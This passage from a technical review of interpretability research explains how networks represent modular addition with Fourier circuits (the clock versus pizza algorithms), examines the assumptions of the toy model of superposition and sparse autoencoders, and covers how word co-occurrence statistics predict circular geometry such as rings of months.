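The published version of the third equation has a minus sign inside the brackets, but the paper's own equations for the two phases give a plus. Under the third equation, D moves towards zero, and the closer it gets, the faster both sizes grow. Larger waves also align faster. No equation for one frequency contains any other frequency, so the waves grow independently, and a small lead becomes a large one. He and colleagues prove that if all waves in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest starting gap will very probably dominate. They call this a lottery, with the random starting phases as the tickets.

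This derivation comes closest of the three to ordinary training, because it uses the standard cross-entropy loss and follows the actual gradient. But it assumes squares, training on all pairs, and tiny starting weights. It also covers only the early stage, when the network's predictions are still almost uniform. For the rest of training, He and colleagues rely on experiments.

They also prove what a trained network computes if its neurons cover all frequencies equally and their phases are evenly spread. The correct answer gets the highest score, but there are two false peaks about half as high, at twice each input mod p. For 17 + 11 with p = 23, the false peaks are at 11 (2 × 17 = 34, which is 11 mod 23) and 22 (2 × 11).

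Their main experiments use ReLU, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, and show all the predicted patterns. Nearly every neuron ended up with one frequency, the output phase was twice the input phase, and all 11 frequencies appeared. To test whether squares are a fair substitute for ReLU, they changed the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with cubes or no activation function. So the finished network depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which squares also have. This is weaker evidence about training, where squares behave worse because a few neurons often grow much faster than the others and dominate the output. For ReLU itself, He and colleagues show only that, in a single training step, small amounts of weight leak from a neuron's frequency into multiples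 of it.

| | Kind of result | Activation function in the proof | Other main assumptions | What it determines | Experiments with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Optimality | Square | All pairs, cubic penalty, at least 4(p − 1) neurons | One frequency per neuron, matching phases, every frequency present | Neurons about 90% pure |
| Kunin and colleagues | Training dynamics, idealised | Square | All pairs, tiny starting weights, neurons activate in groups | Order of frequencies, if the encoding favours some | Main experiment uses squares |
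| He and colleagues | Training dynamics, early stage | Square | All pairs, tiny starting weights of equal size | Which frequency wins in each neuron, matching phases | All predicted patterns at p = 23 |

None of these proofs covers grokking, because they assume the network trains on every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. Knowledge of grokking comes from experiments. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed with only the frequencies it ended up using, and how well it performed without them. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The Fourier circuit then formed gradually up to about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the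 weights, the network did not grok.

At p = 23, He and colleagues saw something similar, where the memorising network already contained a noisy version of the Fourier solution and weight decay pruned the stray frequencies. Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and some networks generalise late and only partially. Such predictions are good evidence for an explanation even without a theorem.

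### The clock and the pizza

The derivations explain why neurons have single frequencies, but two networks can arrange numbers in the same circles and still add them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares one-layer ReLU transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One used standard attention, while the other had its attention fixed to weight every position equally. Both learned circles and added perfectly.

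The transformer with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. It needs to multiply cosines and sines, and attention can do that. The one with fixed attention used what they call the *pizza*. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the slice gives the answer. The scores are:

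clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre. With p = 23 and frequency 1, the pairs 17 + 11 and 20 + 8 both give 5. The clock gives 5 a score of 1 for both pairs, while the pizza gives it 0.68 for the first and only 0.07 for the second. On the circle for frequency 8, the numbers in the second pair are closer together and the factor is 0.85, so using several circles can make up for a low score on one of them.

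This difference makes the two algorithms testable. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula for about 75%. With three circles, the fixed-attention network was 91.4% accurate, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100%.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as ordinary attention made up more of a blend with fixed attention. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once, on different circles.

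The theorems cannot settle which algorithm a ReLU network will use, because they assume an activation that squares its input instead of ReLU. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (x + y)² contains 2xy, so a network with squares can do the clock algorithm's multiplication without attention. ReLU makes it easy to compute absolute values, which the pizza algorithm needs. The squaring assumption makes the proofs manageable and does little harm to the prediction of single frequencies, but it matters a great deal for how the network combines them.

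Even circular embeddings are less certain to appear than the theory might suggest. Of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed their test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some networks had embeddings that looked like lines or three-dimensional curves. But the test was strict, and it examined the embeddings' main directions of variation, which can mix two circles of similar size. Some of the networks that failed may therefore still have used a few clean frequencies.

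### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out the same algorithm in different ways. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set of numbers, called a *coset*, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

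A prime modulus such as 23 has no such sets, but a neuron can still respond to a group of numbers that resembles one. At frequency 5, the numbers nearest to 5 on the circle are 14 and 19, followed by 0 and 10. A neuron at this frequency that responds most strongly to 5 also responds to these four, and McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Neurons at other frequencies respond to other groups that contain 5, and 5, the right answer, is the only candidate that belongs to all the groups. In the table of scores above, for example, 14 scores almost as well as 5 at frequency 5 but very badly at frequency 1.

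One proof shows that first-layer ReLU neurons respond to approximate cosets, provided that their weights are already cosine waves. It therefore assumes the structure that the other derivations try to explain. The evidence given for this assumption comes from experiments on networks with one to four layers, using many prime and composite moduli.

Their most useful result is that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. By their formula, four random frequencies at p = 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than 0.4. In experiments, the number of frequencies learned grew roughly with the logarithm of p, so squaring p would only about double it. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs were the exception and learned every frequency,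 but adding a layer or a trainable embedding cut the number sharply. This accounts for the discrepancy between the theorem of Morwani and colleagues and the transformers, although a proof that a few frequencies are enough doesn't show that training must produce only a few.

The common algorithm is real but less specific. It leaves out how a network computes its scores, so it doesn't capture the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite numbers. The abstract description is useful for judging whether different networks have anything in common, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

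### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is the simplest case of a *group*, a collection of operations that can be done one after another and can each be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another gives another rearrangement. Networks can also learn which rearrangement results from each pair, and researchers who examined these networks came to different conclusions.

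Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks solve all such tasks with one method. It uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix R(g) to each operation g so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. In Morwani and colleagues' summary, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c⁻¹). The trace is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each frequency gives one representation, and the trace is twice the cosine score, so the proposal is a natural extension of the Fourier algorithm.

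Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and, as McCracken and colleagues report, found circuits based on cosets. One coset is the set of 24 rearrangements that move the top card to third place. A circuit can use such sets to combine rearrangements in small steps. For example, if b moves the top card to third place, and a moves the card in third place to fifth, then b followed by a moves the top card to fifth place. Enough facts of this kind determine the whole rearrangement. McCracken and colleagues take this result to refute the claim that all networks multiply representation matrices.

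Both accounts could look well supported because they overlap mathematically. The most familiar representation of a rearrangement of five cards is a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if the card in place j moves to place i. Each entry is 1 exactly when the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. So if a neuron's weights mark one of these cosets, they also come from a single representation, apart from a constant. A researcher who checks whether the weights come from a representation will therefore get a positive result even if the network uses a coset circuit.

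The outputs do not distinguish the two accounts either. For these grids, the trace of R(a)R(b)R(c⁻¹) is the number of cards that c puts in the same place as the right answer does. A coset circuit that adds up its small facts gets the same number. The accounts differ only in the intermediate steps. In a coset circuit, individual neurons should respond identically to every member of a coset. If the network multiplies matrices in general, its neurons could hold any mixture of the matrix entries, and most mixtures would vary within a coset. Telling the accounts apart requires looking at single neurons and intervening on them.

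Morwani and colleagues extend their optimality result to certain groups, including the rearrangements of up to five cards, again with squares and the cubic penalty. In the best network, each neuron's weights come from a single representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears. For five cards, the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons and confines a list of 120 weights to a space of at most 36 dimensions. It does not establish whether the weights within that space mark cosets, which is the point the two sides dispute.

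Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to unify the accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2025). In their description, a neuron's weights belong to one representation and also pick out a finite set of vectors within it that the group permutes. The cosets come from this permutation. They tested the description by turning it into proofs of accuracy for individual networks, which worked for some networks but not all. The unification is therefore partial, but this test is more demanding than checking for a good fit to the weights or outputs.

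### What still needs inspection

For a new network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, trained on all pairs, the derivations give good reason to expect that each neuron will have a single frequency and matching phases, and that every frequency will appear somewhere in the network. With ReLU, the neurons will probably also contain small amounts of other frequencies. Single frequencies are still a reasonable guess for a transformer or a network with trainable embeddings, but that guess rests mainly on experiments.

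Other properties vary between networks that solve the task equally well, and no derivation so far determines them. A Fourier transform of the weights shows which few frequencies a transformer has learned. Keeping only one circle and plotting the right answer's score against the difference between the inputs distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. For rearrangements, the responses of single neurons show whether they follow cosets. A frequency that is visible in the weights may still be unused, as in the first transformer, which had six frequencies in its embeddings but used only five.

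## Which assumptions the toy model of superposition needs

The derivations for modular addition cover networks small enough to train and analyze completely. For language models, researchers more often reason from a *toy model*, a simplified stand-in whose true features they know because they chose them. Simon and colleagues compare such solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. They add that every physical theory breaks down somewhere, and that students should learn the limits along with the theory. One can find a toy model's limits by changing its assumptions one at a time and checking which conclusions still hold.

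*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known toy model in interpretability. The model gives a reason a network might represent more features than it has dimensions, and much of the case for sparse autoencoders depends on it.

### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is usually absent, meaning zero, and whether it is present doesn't depend on the others. When present, its strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

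h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. The model reads the features back using the transpose of W and adds an adjustable offset b (the *bias*) for each feature. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the *importance* of its feature.

Without the ReLU, the best network with m hidden dimensions stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the network can store more features when they are rarer. When Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions, the network kept only two features if all were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

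Overlapping directions cause *interference*, because reading along one also picks up part of the other. But if the two are more than a right angle apart, the false reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors then occur only when several features are present at once, which is uncommon if each is rare.

Elhage and colleagues had two features compete for a single dimension and varied the second feature's rarity and relative importance. The best solution jumped between ignoring the second feature, letting it share the dimension and giving it the whole dimension. They call this abrupt change a phase change. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions split into small groups, with each group perpendicular to the others. The directions within a group formed shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Several of these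 shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would spread out on a sphere.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, is easy to work out by hand. Each feature is present with probability q, independently of the other. Its strength is uniform between 0 and 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise, so the strength has mean q/2, mean square q/3 and variance q/3 − q²/4.

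One option is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the mean for the second. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, q/3 − q²/4.

The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, with zero bias. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only one is present, both readings are exact. If both are present, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. For example, strengths of 0.7 and 0.2 give readings of 0.5 and 0, which are both too low by 0.2. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors together average 1/3. Both features are present with probability q², so the loss is q²/3.

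Sharing therefore gives a lower loss when q²/3 is less than q/3 − q²/4, which is true when q is below 4/7. At q = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 without it, about nine times as high.

This comparison of two recipes does not prove that either is the best possible. Slightly larger weights would lower the second recipe's loss a little further. Elhage and colleagues' theoretical phase diagram has the same limitation, since it compares three solutions they picked. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found a solution they had missed. In that solution, both features have nearly the same weight and the network outputs roughly their average for each. In the example above, this solution's loss is also q/3 − q²/4, so the threshold is still 4/7.

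The calculation also doesn't show which arrangement training will produce. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement to another and often ends in a worse one. For many of their experiments, they trained several networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

### Changing the assumptions

The exact threshold depends on how strong the features are when present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the same example with features that are either fully on or off. Sharing gives an expected squared error of 2q², because both readings are wrong by 1 whenever both features are on. Dropping one feature and guessing its mean gives q − q², so sharing is better only when q is below 1/3. With either kind of feature, though, sharing is better once the features are rare enough.

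Independence matters much more. The loss from opposite directions is one third of the probability that both features are present, so everything depends on how often they coincide. The table gives the losses at q = 0.1 with uniform strengths:

| How the two features occur | Store one, guess the mean of the other | Store both in opposite directions | Store their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
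| Always together | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |

If the features always occur together, opposite directions are the worst of the three options, however rare the features are, and the network does best by merging them. Elhage and colleagues saw this in training. Correlated features took perpendicular directions when there was room, neighbouring directions when there was less, and merged into one when there was less still. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

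Other assumptions are built into the model, so no experiment with it can test them. The model has a fixed list of true features, which are its inputs. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues discuss three definitions of "feature" without settling on one. The definition they had in mind, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, is slightly circular by their own account. The equation h = Wx also forces the model to store each feature along one direction, while Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some concepts in several dimensions or along curves. Finally, the toy model is trained to recover every feature, whereas a language model is trained to predict text.

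The toy model therefore supports the claim that sharing dimensions lowers the loss if activations are sums of directions for rare features that seldom occur together, and if a later step can filter out small errors. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometric shapes would.

Their main evidence at the time was that many real neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is weak support because such neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features have perpendicular directions, rotating those directions 45 degrees from the neurons makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular. They also describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose from random starting weights, in networks with enough dimensions to give each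 feature its own.

### How many features fit

Placing features in opposite pairs only doubles the number that fit, but in spaces with many dimensions the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. This result shows only that there are many directions of which any two are nearly perpendicular, and we can infer little from it about how well features can be read back when several are present. For example, three directions in a plane are as spread out as possible when they are 120 degrees apart. But they add up to zero, so if all three features are present at equal strength, the activation is the same as if none were, and no decoder can tell the difference.

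The useful bounds on width therefore depend on the decoder and on k, the largest number of features present at once. Shi and colleagues collect results showing that a single linear readout needs a width of roughly k² log d to work for every combination of k out of d features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation can work with a width of about k log(d/k), given suitable directions. Doubling k roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear readout and roughly doubles it for the sparse decoder.

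A linear probe could score badly on a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly. In the worked example, no linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, but at q = 0.1 the ReLU readout explains about 95%.

In the toy model, k grows with the total number of features, n, because each feature has a fixed probability, q, of being present. Elhage and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to find that the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of nq log(1/q). For a given q, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. With the number of dimensions fixed, making every feature ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the maximum number of features nearly sevenfold.

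Networks must also compute new features from stored ones, such as whether a sentence mentions both a river and a bank, and this takes far more neurons than storing features does. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose that changing only a network's weights must be enough to make it put 1,000 features into any order. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. At eight bits per weight, a single square weight matrix would have to connect at least 33 neurons. In general, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, while the number they can store may be exponential in n. For pairwise combinations like the river and the bank, Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit when only a few inputs are present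 at a time.

The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family. A network that has to perform only one of them, such as leaving the order unchanged, may need much less. The limit also assumes that both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition, and Adler and Shavit note that an earlier construction without this requirement beats their bound. Capacity also depends on the method of computing. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts Adler and Shavit's near-quadratic capacity, which relies on rounding the features off after every stage, with a construction by Hänni and colleagues that keeps the features only approximately readable and reaches about n^1.5. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) examines how many features a vector of fixed width can hold under different error criteria. In one regime, reading off a combination of features requires no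 capacity beyond that needed to recover the features themselves. Anyone who quotes "the capacity of a layer" should therefore say what the layer has to do, how accurately, and for which inputs.

Elhage and colleagues found evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, a task that takes two neurons per feature if none are shared. As the features became rarer, more neurons served several features at once. But such results need checking. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) recounts that one group trained a network to compute more functions than it had neurons, and another group later showed that it was not computing in superposition. The paper found that this kind of network probably does compute in superposition when trained on the fourth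 power of the error, which penalizes large errors more than the usual square does. The choice of loss, an assumption that is easy to overlook, therefore seems to have decided the outcome.

### A predicted law for language models

A toy model is more trustworthy if it predicts a number that researchers can measure in real networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived such a number for how loss falls as models get wider. In their version of the toy model, some features are more frequent than others, as words are. If superposition is weak, the network drops the rarer features, and the loss depends on how frequent those are. If it is strong, the network keeps all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. The average squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss should also fall as 1/m almost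 regardless of the frequencies, though it falls faster if a few features are far more common than the rest. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a state between the two, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took the features' directions from the matrix that turns the final activation into a prediction. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a part that shrinks with width, and that part fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of DeepMind models, they inferred an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06 from published figures. By the first estimate, doubling the width removes about 47% of the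 width-dependent loss, while the theory predicts 50%.

This is better evidence than neurons with mixed responses, because the measured exponent could easily have been 0.3. But it is less decisive than it looks. The overlaps add little, since random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and fifty thousand tokens can't avoid overlapping in a few thousand dimensions. Wider language models are also usually deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also did not solve their model rigorously. They added a term that pushes every direction towards length one to get strong superposition, and they leave open why language models reach the same state without it. Even if the law is exactly right, it describes the total overlap among a known list of tokens and can't identify the direction for a concept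 such as honesty.

The toy model also predicted that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, and that training against such inputs reduces superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was demanding relative to the network's capacity, but that the number of features could grow when the task was simple. This result depends on the reliability of sparse autoencoders, which the paper used to measure superposition.

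### Features that occur together

Language breaks the assumption that features are independent, since a text that mentions Christmas is likely to mention December too. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues but fed it data from real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The features were still known in advance, but they were correlated as words are in actual writing.

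Under these conditions, interference can help. If "December" slightly raises the reading for "Christmas", the higher reading is often correct, because the two words tend to occur together. Networks with few dimensions, or with a penalty on large weights, placed words that occur together near each other. Related words formed clusters, and the months formed a ring in calendar order. The penalty has this effect because keeping d features apart takes a total squared weight of about d, while storing only the m main patterns of co-occurrence takes m. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the months, although none of their directions were perpendicular.

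The network hardly recovered the word "Beatles" on its own. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it, because the band members' surnames raised the network's output for "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal. Both mechanisms can therefore operate in one network. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a theory of when each mechanism dominates.

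Prieto and colleagues also show that the same data can produce different shapes depending on the network's width. With twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve. A ring found in a narrow network may therefore be missing from a wider one trained on identical data. Rings can also form without correlated inputs, as in networks that learn modular addition, where circles arise because the task requires sines and cosines. To tell the two cases apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches which features occur together in the data.

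### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reverses the toy model, because it receives only activations and has to find both the features' directions and their strengths. The toy result shows only that packing sparse features together would help a network that had a list of them. It doesn't show that a language model's activations are made from such a list, that only one list fits them, or that an autoencoder would find the right one. So even if networks use superposition, the directions an autoencoder finds may not be the network's features.

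An autoencoder can learn the wrong features even when it reconstructs activations perfectly. Suppose a network has separate directions for red, blue, square and circle, and every input is one coloured shape. Each activation is then the sum of two directions. An autoencoder could instead learn four directions for "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". This dictionary would be the same size and also reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would need only one active direction per input instead of two. Training rewards sparsity, so it would favour the combinations over the features the network actually has.

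Shi and colleagues distinguish recovering a feature's value from identifying its direction. The guarantees from compressed sensing are about recovering the value, and they assume that the directions are already known.

Autoencoders can fail to recover the true features even when the data fit the hypothesis perfectly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one of the four types they tested, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but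 TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%.

On real language models, where the true features are unknown, autoencoders with largely random directions score almost as well on the usual tests as fully trained ones, and autoencoders trained from different random starts often find different features. In the artificial data, when some features were more frequent than others, the autoencoders found mostly the common ones. So if an autoencoder has no direction for a rare concept, that is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

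## How to test geometry predicted from the training data

The months formed a ring in Prieto and colleagues' network because neighbouring months tend to occur together in Wikipedia. This suggests that researchers could test a geometric finding more strictly by measuring the training text, deriving the arrangement it implies, and only then looking at the network. Two theories allow this. One starts from how often words occur near each other, and the other from what a perfect predictor would have to track.

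### Circles and maps without a theory

The observations came first. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that language models represent in a plane rather than along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a plane with many similar directions, so they grouped these and plotted what each group represented. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

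Gurnee and Tegmark had found a similar regularity in language model activations, from which a linear probe could recover the latitude and longitude of a place or the date of a historical event. Nobody had yet derived the circles or these linear representations from anything more basic.

### From word counts to circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace both to one property of text. For every pair of words i and j, they count how often the two occur within 16 words of each other and compare this with chance:

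M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability the pair would have if the words were unrelated. Unrelated words score 0, words that occur together three times as often as they would by chance score 1, and every score lies between −2 and 2.

Karkada and others had already shown that word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from such counts, approximately finds the leading *eigenvectors* of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix. The scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's size, supplies one coordinate of every word's vector.

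If the vectors have enough dimensions, the twelve-by-twelve block of scores between months determines how the month vectors lie relative to one another. Karkada and colleagues assume that this block has *translation symmetry*, meaning that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are, as in the earlier example of weekday names. Each row of the block is then the row above it shifted by one place, so the block is a *circulant* matrix.

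The eigenvectors of every symmetric circulant matrix are waves. To see why, number the months m = 0 to 11 and give each one the value cos(θm), where θ is a multiple of 30° so that the wave fits the year. The matrix replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve, in which the months d places before and after get the same weight. For each such pair,

cos(θ(m + d)) + cos(θ(m − d)) = 2 cos(θd) cos(θm)

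so every pair contributes a multiple of cos(θm), and the wave comes back with its shape unchanged. The same holds for sin(θm), with the same eigenvalue. As with the numbers in modular addition, the two coordinates together place the months around a circle, once round at θ = 30° and twice at θ = 60°, where January and July land on the same spot.

The size of each circle depends on how quickly the scores fall as the gap between months grows. In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7, the variance of the circle with n turns is proportional to

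aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

When σ = 1, which corresponds to six months, a₁² is 0.184 and a₂² is 0.049, so the once-a-year circle has about 3.7 times the variance of the twice-a-year circle. These values come from the limit of many evenly spaced words. The exact formula for twelve months gives a ratio of about 3.5, with 61% of the variance on the once-a-year circle and 17% on the twice-a-year circle. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a plain circle, and adding the third direction bends it into a saddle.

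The order of the circles is a safer prediction than the ratio. In the real counts, a month's score with itself doesn't fit the exponential curve. Correcting this adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which changes the ratios but not the waves or their order. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text. Karkada and colleagues prove a version without that assumption, and report that their predictions usually get the absolute size of the waves wrong but their frequencies and relative sizes right.

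### Known shapes and new predictions

Karkada and colleagues knew about the circles and maps before they built the theory, so explaining them was not a risky test, but two other consequences of the theory were new.

One prediction is that plotting any two coordinates against each other gives a *Lissajous curve*, the looping path of a point that swings at one rate horizontally and another vertically. Once σ has been measured in the text, the theory gives the frequencies, phases and proportions of these curves, so their shape doesn't have to be fitted to the embeddings. For historical years, which don't wrap around as months do, the theory predicts waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. Word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. The kinks also support the theory, because Wikipedia's many articles about the wars break the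 symmetry at those dates.

The other new prediction is how quickly a linear probe's error in reading a date or position falls as the probe gets more coordinates. A straight scale is a sum of waves, and the slow waves contribute most. For evenly spaced words on a ring, where each circle takes two coordinates, the unexplained share of the variation is 39% with one circle, 24% with two, 11% with five and 6% with ten, so doubling the number of circles roughly halves the error. Ten randomly chosen directions among 120 would leave about 92% unexplained, compared with 11% for the ten coordinates of five circles. The error for the years 1900 to 2020 fell at the predicted rate, although the proof covers only concepts that wrap around.

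These tests are less independent of the theory than they may seem. Karkada and colleagues computed their word embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of the matrix, so if the text has the symmetry, the algebra almost guarantees the curves. The tests show that real text is close enough to symmetric for the curves to appear, but they don't show that a language model trained on it will have the same geometry.

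### Removing the pairs of months

If the ring comes from how often pairs of months occur together, removing that information should destroy the ring. In their abstract, Karkada and colleagues describe the test as removing all sentences containing two months, but in the experiment they set the score for every pair of months to zero, as if the months were unrelated. The months still formed a ring in the right order with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

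They explain this with a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that influences many words at once, which here is the time of year. "Ski" is more common in winter and "beach" in summer, so each occurs more often near the names of some months than others. If every seasonal word has its own peak in the year, the association between any two of them depends only on the distance between their peaks, and the same waves appear across the whole seasonal vocabulary. The eigenvalues of these waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the pairs of months changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the deletion hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

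Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation by building embeddings from small vocabularies. The months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the ring without any scores between months, but the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of seasonal words.

The result makes deletion tests harder to interpret. A structure may survive the removal of the most obvious statistics because other words carry the same information, so its survival does not refute a data-based explanation. A stricter test would disturb the seasonal pattern in many words at once and check whether the ring disappears. The recovery also depends on the vectors having too few dimensions to reproduce every score, because vectors with enough dimensions would reproduce the deletions as well.

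### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings, but for language models their evidence is that the shapes match. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a ring of months, an open curve of years and slow waves across the map of the United States, much as the theory predicts. Gemma's activations also reflect how text is split into tokens. The model reads years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735 and 1835 are similar. For the states, the strongest pattern separated one-token names from two-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. The theory also doesn't account for context. Without context, "May" sits off the ring because it is also a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, it moves into place through the layers.

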